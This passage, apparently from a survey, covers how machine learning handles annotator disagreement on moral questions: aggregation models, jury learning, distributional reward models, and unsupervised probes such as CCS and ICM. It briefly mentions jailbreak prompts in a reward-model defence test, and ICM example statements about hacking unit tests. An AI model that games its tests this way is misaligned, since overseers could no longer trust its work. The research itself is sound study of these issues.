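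The two dissenters now have poor reliability scores, so their "acceptable" verdicts on unrelated acts also count for less. If a later case goes only to them and one of the other three, and they call the act acceptable while the third annotator calls it wrong, majority voting would store "acceptable". Dawid and Skene's method, even with a 2% slip rate for each annotator, would be about 99% sure that the act is wrong. The method makes the result depend less on who is on the panel, but it removes the minority view more thoroughly than a vote does.

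*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the method "a popularity contest for labels", because it measures each annotator's reliability by agreement with the others, as Lourie and colleagues did when they screened workers. When dissenters share a moral outlook, the labels that the method counts as errors are not errors, and they are not independent of one another. An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each case is, so it can classify the quitting case as hard, but it still assumes that the case has one right answer.

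*NUTMEG* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing the true label to differ between groups of annotators, while still estimating each annotator's competence. In the example, it could infer "wrong" for one group and "acceptable" for the other, and still discount a careless member of either. In tests on synthetic and real data, it recovered the labels of distinct groups and reduced the effect of spam. The method requires each annotator's group as an input, and a person who disagrees with most of their own group can still receive a low competence estimate.

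### A separate output for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues predict each annotator's labels separately, without first deciding who is right. A shared language model, in their case BERT, turns a text *x*<sub>i</sub> into a numerical representation, and a small output layer for each annotator turns this into that person's predicted label. Training minimises the total loss

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell\big(y_{ij},\, p^{(j)}(y \mid x_i)\big)$$

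where *A*<sub>i</sub> is the set of people who labelled text *i* and ℓ penalises wrong predictions. Annotators who did not label the text contribute nothing to the loss for it. The method needs enough labels from each person to learn that person's habits.

One study trained a single model to predict each annotator's labels separately, using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators. Taking the majority of the model's 18 predictions scored 59.5 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels. Training took only about 9% longer. Training 18 separate models took about eight times as long and scored 53.5, because some annotators had supplied too few labels.

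The spread of the predictions also matched real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. The researchers calculated the spread by multiplying the share of predictions that were "hate" by the share that were "not hate", which gives a maximum of 0.25. The spread averaged 0.17 where the model got the majority label wrong and 0.05 where it was right. A developer could send cases with a wide spread to a human moderator.

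The results were weaker on a second dataset, in which 82 people labelled emotions in Reddit comments. The method beat the majority model on only two of six emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept just the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it beat the majority model on four, but most of the differences were within the variation between runs. For some annotators and emotions, the training data contained no positive examples.

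Separate outputs for each annotator preserve consistent errors along with consistent opinions. If an annotator regularly misses the word "without", that person's output will learn to make the same mistake. Separate outputs can also suggest disagreement that the labels don't contain. Every annotator who saw the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hate speech, but only 44% of the outputs did. Most of those outputs predict the verdicts of people who never saw the post, so the data can't show how many of them are wrong.

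### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues wanted to predict the verdicts of thousands of annotators, most of whom had labelled very few examples. They borrowed a method from film recommendation that predicts a person's taste from a few of their ratings and the ratings of similar people. Their model combines representations of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups.

A developer then chooses the composition of a jury of, for example, 12 people. The system picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their answers and calculates the jury's decision. It repeats this with many different juries of the same composition and returns the median result. It also reports how often the juries reached a different verdict.

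In the quitting case, this makes a hidden choice explicit but does not settle it. Suppose that 30% of the population have jobs that either side can end at any moment, and that quitting without notice is considered wrong by only 20% of this group but 60% of the population overall. About 77% of everyone else must then consider it wrong. A jury that matches the population will usually say "wrong". If the developer instead gives eight of the 12 seats to people with such jobs, the expected number of votes for "wrong" falls from 7.2 to 4.7, and the usual verdict becomes "acceptable".

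The researchers trained the jury learning system on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same rating of a comment for every annotator. A version given people's demographic groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from individual annotators' past ratings. The standard model was particularly poor at predicting Black annotators' ratings, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

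Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 juries they analysed, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

The same flexibility lets developers choose a jury that will give the verdict they want. The system can calculate the smallest change in membership that would reverse a decision. Gordon and colleagues intended this calculation to show how much a verdict depends on the jury, and they present jury learning as a tool for well-intentioned users. They also warn that a model that relies too much on data from similar people can erase unusual views, especially in small groups. A developer might then believe that a group is represented when the model is mostly predicting other people's opinions.

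### Rewards learned from divided preferences

The standard reward model in RLHF turns people's comparisons into one score for each reply. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examined what that score represents when annotators disagree. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences the annotators but is missing from the model's input, including an annotator's identity, values and momentary mistakes.

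They prove that the standard method ranks replies by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another reply:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of possible replies. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

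Suppose a user asks whether it is all right to quit without notice, and there are three possible replies. The table gives each reply one invented value for the 60% who think this is wrong and another for the 40% who think it is acceptable. The last column compares each reply only with the other two, which does not change the ranking.

| Reply | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count |
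|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's wrong" | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "People disagree, for these reasons" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| "It's fine" | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Everybody likes the second reply almost as much as their favourite, so it has by far the highest average value. The reward model still ranks "It's wrong" first, because comparisons record which reply people prefer but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

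Borda counts also reward strategic answers. If the 40% pretend to like the second reply best, its count rises to 0.7 and it overtakes "It's wrong", which they like least. The counts also depend on which replies are included. If two clumsier versions of "It's fine" are added and everyone ranks them just below the original, the original's count rises to 0.7, while "It's wrong" stays at 0.6. The reward model would then score the minority's answer highest, even though no annotator has changed their mind.

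Average value gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, so it is not automatically the better standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Averaging protects the low-income minority, who have a great deal at stake. On a moral question, it could also let a few fanatics outweigh everyone else.

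Their alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each reply. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the training loss when an annotator prefers reply *a* to reply *b* is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ suggests that hidden context strongly affects how people value the reply. A 60/40 split between two replies is not enough to determine it, because a small difference in means with little spread fits as well as a large difference with a lot of spread. The model needs comparisons with other replies.

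The researchers tested the method on comparisons in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one, without giving the model the instruction that applied. The replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the mixture, so the method detected the conflict. The researchers also used it to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to obtain harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of these prompts. A model that ranked replies by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores did so for 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower.

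This test had two clearly different instructions, but moral disagreement seldom divides so neatly. The method also treats random mistakes as hidden context, so a wide range of scores can come from either a divided public or careless annotators. Judging replies by their lowest scores would probably favour replies like "People disagree, for these reasons", because few people would strongly dislike them. It would also give a small group nearly a veto over replies that most people find helpful.

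### What recent tests have found

The 2025 round of Learning with Disagreements, a public competition, compared many of these approaches on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams on four tasks: recognising irony, sarcasm, paraphrases, and whether one statement follows from another. None of the datasets consists of moral verdicts. Teams predicted the share of annotators who chose each label, the answers of individual annotators, or both.

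The table compares the best system for predicting individual annotators' answers with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. For sarcasm and paraphrases, which annotators rated on a scale, the error is the average distance from the true rating as a share of the scale.

| Task | Annotators | Error of the baseline | Error of the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
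| Sarcasm | 872 | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 36.2% | 8.0% |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 4 | 34.5% | 12.4% |

The largest gains came where the same four people had labelled hundreds of items and explained their answers. The best systems used these explanations, which a dataset containing only verdicts lacks. For irony, only the winning system was significantly better than the baseline.

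Predictions of the share of annotators who would call an item ironic were also imprecise. The best system was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Part of this error is unavoidable because each item had only about five annotators. If 60% of the population would call an item ironic, a model that predicted exactly 60% would still miss the share in a panel of five by about 17 points on average. With panels this small, the score cannot clearly distinguish a good model of disagreement from a mediocre one.

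The three best teams overall first predicted individual annotators' answers, then combined those predictions into shares. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of these teams gave a large language model examples of each annotator's previous answers. The winning team found that such examples greatly improved its results, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team, which used a smaller model, did benefit from knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

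Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Gender or nationality may therefore be a poor guide to someone's view of quitting without notice. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping annotators by how much their labels agree, which doesn't rely on demographics but still requires labels from each person.

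Leonardelli and colleagues note that everyone whose answers the systems had to predict also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore did not test predictions for new people. A public chatbot usually has no record of a new user's moral judgements, so it would have to rely on demographic information or a prediction for the whole population.

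## Finding moral distinctions in a model's representations without labels

Before a language model outputs a word, it converts its input text into long lists of numbers. If these numbers differ systematically between descriptions of acceptable and wrong acts, researchers can use them to classify an act without asking the model a question or giving it labelled cases. But the numbers also reflect topic, tone and wording, and a method without labels may pick up any of these instead. The experiments below used models released between 2018 and 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the mathematical arguments do not depend on the model.

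### Embeddings and principal components

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together, so "steal money" should be nearer to "rob a bank" than to "bake bread". The list has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything by itself. A direction through the space can be easier to interpret, for example if texts become more formal along it.

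Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. It subtracts the average point x̄ from every point and then chooses the vector *w* of length 1 that maximises

$$\sum_i \big(w \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})\big)^2$$

This *w* is the first principal component. Multiplying a point by it, after subtracting the average, gives the point's score. Here is an invented example with two dimensions, in which the average is already zero:

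| Phrase | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| help | (2, 1) | 2.23 |
| thank | (1, 1) | 1.38 |
| lie | (−1, −1) | −1.38 |
| steal | (−2, −1) | −2.23 |

The first component is about (0.85, 0.53) and accounts for 98% of the variance. A new phrase, "quit without notice", at (−1, 0.5) would score −0.59, on the same side as lying and stealing.

PCA found this direction without any verdicts, but only because the four phrases differ mainly in how acceptable they are. If two phrases had been about cooking and two about travel, it would probably have separated cooking from travel. PCA also doesn't determine which end of the direction is good, because *w* and −*w* fit the data equally well, so someone has to look at a few phrases to find out.

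### The moral direction

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues applied PCA to BERT, a Google language model trained mainly on books and English Wikipedia. They started with a list of verbs, including "thank", "comfort", "murder", "slander", "eat" and "travel". The list has 54 verbs according to the main text, but 64 in the supplement.

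The researchers inserted each verb into ten question templates, such as "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". They used a version of BERT designed for whole sentences to turn each question into an embedding, then averaged the ten embeddings for each verb. They ran PCA on the averages and called the first component the moral direction. To score a new phrase, they multiplied its embedding by this component and rescaled the result so that "kill people" got −1.

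The first component accounted for 25.6% of the variance between the verbs. The second and third components had almost no correlation with people's moral judgements.

To compare the scores with human opinion, Schramowski and colleagues asked 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online workers in ten countries 117 yes/no questions, such as "Should I kill time?". They rescaled the share of "yes" answers to run from −1 to 1. The correlation with BERT's scores was 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online workers, so a straight line would account for about 61% of the variation in human ratings. Some individual scores were far off:

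| Action | BERT | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

Killing people and killing time get different scores, so the direction responds to more than the verb. But a high correlation is fairly easy to get on this list because it contains many extreme acts. A method that separates murder from greeting a friend will do well even if it ranks ordinary cases badly.

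The scores also don't measure disagreement. The students split evenly on eating meat and about 90% of the online workers approved of it, but BERT gives it a single score that matches neither group. A score of zero could mean either that people are divided or that nobody has strong feelings about the act.

A further test used 966 pairs of similar scenarios from ETHICS, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. The method scored the acceptable scenario higher in 84.2% of pairs. This is good for a method trained without moral labels, but choosing between two scenarios is easier than judging one, because each pair contains exactly one wrong act and the method needs no threshold for wrongness.

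Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to filter text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. As GPT-2 chose each word, the filter removed candidates that would have given the text a negative score, but always kept at least five. For prompts that were already toxic, the chance that at least one of ten continuations was toxic fell from 71% to 31%.

### How much the choice of verbs contributes

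The supplement lists 24 mostly kind or pleasant verbs, then 24 harmful ones and 16 others. The researchers did not give PCA these groupings, but their choice of verbs makes good versus bad the most obvious contrast among them. They picked the verbs using an earlier method that compared a question's embedding with those of the answers "yes" and "no", so they already had an estimate of which verbs were good or bad.

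To test how much the choice of verbs mattered, the researchers repeated the analysis with three random sets of 64 common English verbs. The resulting directions had correlations of 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01 with human ratings. The first two were therefore somewhat related to moral judgement, perhaps helped by templates such as "Is it good behaviour to …?". The third was not, although its verbs included "kill", "hit" and "protest". When the researchers chose a new set of clearly good and bad verbs, with none from the original list, its direction had a correlation of 0.92 with the original. The choice of particular good and bad verbs therefore matters little, but choosing verbs for that contrast gives a much more reliable result than choosing them at random.

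Selecting the verbs is a weak form of supervision. It requires far less work than labelling thousands of cases. A mistake about one verb would have little effect on the direction, but a consistent bias in the list could affect every score. The positive verbs also include "relax", "enjoy" and "cheer", so the direction may partly measure whether an activity sounds pleasant rather than whether it is moral.

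### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid relying on a hand-picked contrast. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

In CCS, the researcher writes each yes/no question twice, once with each answer. For the question "Is it wrong to quit a job without notice?", one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researcher gives both texts to a language model and records its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text, at the last word. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations comes from the different last words. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the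 "No" texts.

A small classifier, the probe, then turns each normalised activation φ̃(*x*) into a probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and *b* to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

$$L = \underbrace{\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

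Here *x*⁺ is the text with "Yes" and *x*⁻ the text with "No". The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy that condition without learning anything, so the confidence term also requires one of the probabilities to be low. For a single question, the loss works out as follows:

| p(Yes text) | p(No text) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
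|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probe's answer is the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), which is 0.9 in the first row and 0.1 in the second. The two rows give opposite answers with the same loss, so training cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues describe a way that could in principle settle this without labels, using statements joined by "and". In their experiments, they calculated accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, which requires labels.

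This would raise a random probe's average score on 400 test questions only from 50% to about 52%. But a probe that is right only 40% of the time would be credited with 60%. For moral cases, a few undisputed verdicts would normally be enough to choose the direction.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, covering tasks such as classifying film reviews, completing stories and answering factual questions. None consisted of moral judgements. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after an adjustment to make both answers equally common, and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, which suggests that the models represent correct answers similarly across tasks.

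The researchers also wanted CCS to work when a model's output is unreliable. To test this, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the model's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual rather than because the answers were wrong.

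CCS assumes that every question has a clear answer, but many moral questions don't. Burns and colleagues left such questions for future work. If 60% of people think quitting without notice is wrong, a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. The training therefore favours a confident verdict on contested cases, as majority labels do in supervised learning.

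### Why the loss does not single out truth

CCS would be a reliable way to find truth if few other features satisfied its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy it. Let *h*(*q*) be 1 if question *q* has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature could be whether the case takes place at work, which has nothing to do with the right answer. Now take a probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*). Its loss is

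$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0$$

The second term is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. This probe answers "yes" to every question about work and "no" to all the others, and no probe can have a lower loss.

A second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, the construction replaces both of its probabilities with 1 minus their value. The proof uses a corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, because the original term favours low probabilities.

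The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe might not be able to represent them, and training might not find them. The first problem is less serious when the activations have more dimensions than there are training questions, because a linear probe can then usually produce any set of answers to those questions. Which answers it learns then depends on how strongly each feature stands out in the activations, called its salience.

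Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews that the probe had to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. Without these words, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods classified most reviews correctly, using activations from DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. With the words added, accuracy fell to chance. PCA mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed", and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values. A probe trained on labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained the information needed to classify them.

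Real datasets wouldn't have "Banana" added to them, but texts about moral questions often contain somebody's opinion. In a similar experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen view attributed to a character called Alice, and the unsupervised methods tended to predict Alice's view instead of the right answer. The researchers note that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the prompt. Either way, a probe could make the same mistake with the Reddit story in which a friend calls the author rude for shutting the door on a salesperson.

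Farquhar and colleagues doubt that extending CCS with further rules of logic would solve the problem. A language model has to predict text by people with many different outlooks, so it probably represents what various political groups and cultures believe. Each set of beliefs can be consistent, and would then pass the same tests as the truth. Burns had suggested that only a few features would pass, so that someone could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long.

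This objection is especially serious for moral judgements. With a factual question, someone can often check which candidate is right. But if a model represents both what employers and what employees think about quitting without notice, both sets of verdicts may be consistent, so consistency gives no reason to prefer either. A researcher who picks one is supplying a judgement that would otherwise have come from labels.

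### Normalising within clusters

"Banana" affects the probe even though it appears in both the positive and the negative version of a prompt and should cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that this happens because models also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". These combinations differ between the two versions, so they remain after the subtraction.

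Their repair first sorts the pairs into clusters. It uses the average of the two activations in each pair, which should contain the added word but not the answer. It then subtracts a separate average for each cluster. Suppose the difference between the two versions, measured along one direction, has these values:

| Pair | Difference | After subtracting the overall average (0) | After subtracting the cluster average |
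|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, positive review | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Banana, negative review | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Shed, positive review | −4 | −4 | 1 |
| Shed, negative review | −6 | −6 | −1 |

With the overall average, the sign shows which word the prompt contains. With the cluster averages, it shows whether the review is positive.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the tests from Farquhar's team with Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The last test used factual claims and compared a plain prompt with one that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". The table gives accuracies:

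| Test | Method | Standard normalisation | Within clusters | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Plain prompt | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| | PCA | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Professor Smith | CCS | 76% | 76% | 81% |
| | PCA | 79% | 79% | 81% |

The repair worked well against random words. When the prompt contained Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but hardly helped PCA. The original problem was milder here than in the earlier study, since only a few of the Mistral probes learned Alice's view. The repair made no difference to the effect of the Professor Smith prompt, because that prompt changes how the model represents the answers to all of the cases rather than adding a distracting feature to some of them. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does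 not separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

Moral cases could also cause a new problem for this repair. The film reviews were a mix of positive and negative, but a cluster of moral cases about torture might consist almost entirely of wrong acts. Subtracting the cluster's average would then remove the feature that marks them as wrong, and the probe could learn little from them. Balancing the verdicts within each cluster would prevent this, but it would require knowing the verdicts first.

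### Training embeddings with and without moral labels

The methods so far leave the language model unchanged and look for a single distinction between right and wrong. *Morality is Non-Binary* (Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah, 2024) retrained the embeddings and looked for several moral categories. It used 35,108 English tweets on subjects such as Black Lives Matter, the 2016 presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. Annotators had marked each tweet with categories from moral foundations theory, in which each foundation pairs a virtue with a vice, such as care with harm.

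Both versions of the training use contrastive learning, which moves some pairs of texts closer together and others further apart. For a tweet with embedding *h*<sub>i</sub> and a matching example *h*<sub>i</sub>⁺, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h_i,\, h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h_i,\, h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The sum in the denominator runs over a small batch of examples, so the loss is low when the tweet is much closer to its match than to the other examples.

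The unsupervised version uses no labels and matches each tweet with itself, processed again with parts of the network randomly switched off. The supervised version matches each tweet with another that has the same moral categories. It also selects tweets to push away, which carry either the opposite virtue or vice, or categories from other foundations.

Park and colleagues trained on 90% of the tweets. To test whether the results carried over to other data, they took words from a dictionary compiled for moral foundations theory and clustered them by their embeddings. *Purity* is the share of words that belong to the most common category in their cluster. The silhouette coefficient, which Mokhberian and colleagues used to filter labels, here measures how clearly the clusters are separated.

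| Embeddings | Purity, 10 clusters | Silhouette, 10 clusters | Number of clusters with the best silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before moral training | 0.56 | 0.06 | 2 |
| Trained without labels | 0.45 | 0.03 | 15 |
| Trained with labels | 0.71 | 0.14 | 9 |

Training with labels therefore raised purity by 15 percentage points compared with the original embeddings, while training without labels lowered it by 11. The best number of clusters after supervised training was also close to the theory's ten categories. For the original embeddings it was two, which fits the single division between good and bad that Schramowski and colleagues found.

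The supervised embeddings also separated the categories on held-out tweets. Pairs of tweets about care had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.08 for pairs with one tweet about care and one about cheating. Plots of the other two sets of embeddings showed no distinguishable clusters.

Park and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that human labels are essential for capturing several moral values. The unsupervised training pushes each tweet away from randomly chosen others, including tweets that express the same moral concern, so it doesn't train the model to group them. Another unsupervised method might do better. The original embeddings had also already received supervised training for a different purpose, so the comparison isn't purely between labels and no labels.

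A model's representations can contain the information even if they don't form clusters. In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, all the unsupervised methods classified texts by topic no better than chance, while a probe trained on labels could do the task using the same activations. Training such a probe on the original tweet embeddings would show how much moral information they already contained.

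The labels also introduced unwanted patterns. Tweets about care and purity were fairly close together, with a similarity of about 0.5, although nothing in the training procedure linked the two. Park and colleagues found that the word "god" was common in both, especially in tweets about Hurricane Sandy relief. The model may therefore have learned a connection between the two values that reflects one storm and the people who tweeted about it.

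Disagreement among the annotators affected the embeddings too. Between three and eight people labelled each tweet, and a tweet kept only the categories chosen by a majority. If no category had a majority, the tweet was labelled "non-moral", so that label covers both tweets with no moral content and tweets whose moral content people disagreed about. In the supervised embeddings, non-moral tweets were scattered among all the other categories and were hardly more similar to one another than to tweets about harm or betrayal.

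## Having a model label moral cases by internal coherence

Contrast-Consistent Search compares each statement only with its negation, and features unrelated to truth can pass that test. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses a stricter test, in which a model should be able to predict each label from the labels on all the other cases. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICM for tasks that people cannot judge reliably. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei then used it to label moral cases.

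### How ICM scores a set of labels

Suppose a base model has to label claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as true or false. ICM puts all the other claims and their current labels into the prompt, adds the claim in question, and records the probability that the model gives to its current label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

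Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a claim, *y*<sub>i</sub> is its label, and *D* is the set of labelled claims. Wen and colleagues call this sum *mutual predictability*. It is high when a single concept, such as politeness, explains all the labels.

Labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same. To discourage this, the researcher supplies a rule of *logical consistency*, for example that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. If *I*(*D*) is the number of contradictions, the score is

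$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D)$$

where α is usually 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check code, and hacking them means passing them without solving the problem. Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, nor can 3 and 4. The table compares four ways of labelling the statements. The probabilities are invented, and *I* counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

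| Labels for 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × *P* | *I* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.97 | −6.1 | 4 | −10.1 |

The labels in the second row are as consistent as those in the first, but they reverse the meaning of "harmless". CCS cannot choose between two such sets, but ICM can, because the base model has learned from text how people use the word.

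The last row scores slightly higher than the first despite its two contradictions. At α = 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score only as much as a drop in one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.86. This small penalty helps explain why Wen and colleagues still found many contradictions when they relied on the score alone. They added a step that repairs contradictions directly.

### How it searches for labels

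A set of 1,000 claims has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible labellings, far too many to check, so ICM builds up a good one gradually:

1. It gives eight randomly chosen claims random labels.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to one that already has a label, which allows it to correct earlier mistakes.
3. It gives this claim the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and takes the one with the highest score.
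5. It keeps the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by an amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability *e*<sup>−Δ/*T*</sup>.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. The "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers *U* by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. In one test, Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, and the final accuracy fell only moderately.

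### Results outside ethics

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama models on four tasks: checking solutions to school maths problems, recognising common misconceptions, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows the accuracy with labels from each source and the accuracy of a CCS probe.

| Task | ICM labels | Dataset's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
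|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Better reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

Choosing the better reply is the closest of these tasks to a moral judgement, and the only one on which ICM beat the dataset's training labels. Each training label came from one annotator, while the test labels were the majority verdicts of four people. ICM therefore predicted a panel's verdict better than single annotators' labels did, perhaps because it avoided their mistakes and personal tastes. A fairer test of human supervision would also use panels for the training labels.

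The team then used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, which was itself probably trained on human preferences. Wen, Ankner and colleagues report a stronger result with the older Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the same project. In that test, the assistant trained without human labels did better than the one trained with them.

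ICM does not necessarily compare better with human labels as models get stronger. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model trained on ICM labels was slightly better than the one trained on human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but worse on average for Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to beat human labels once models are better than people at the task.

### Equally accurate labels with different mistakes

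ICM's labels contain mistakes, so its success might only mean that the models tolerate mistakes. To test this, Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with random errors. Llama models did substantially better with ICM's labels as examples in the prompt than with these other sets.

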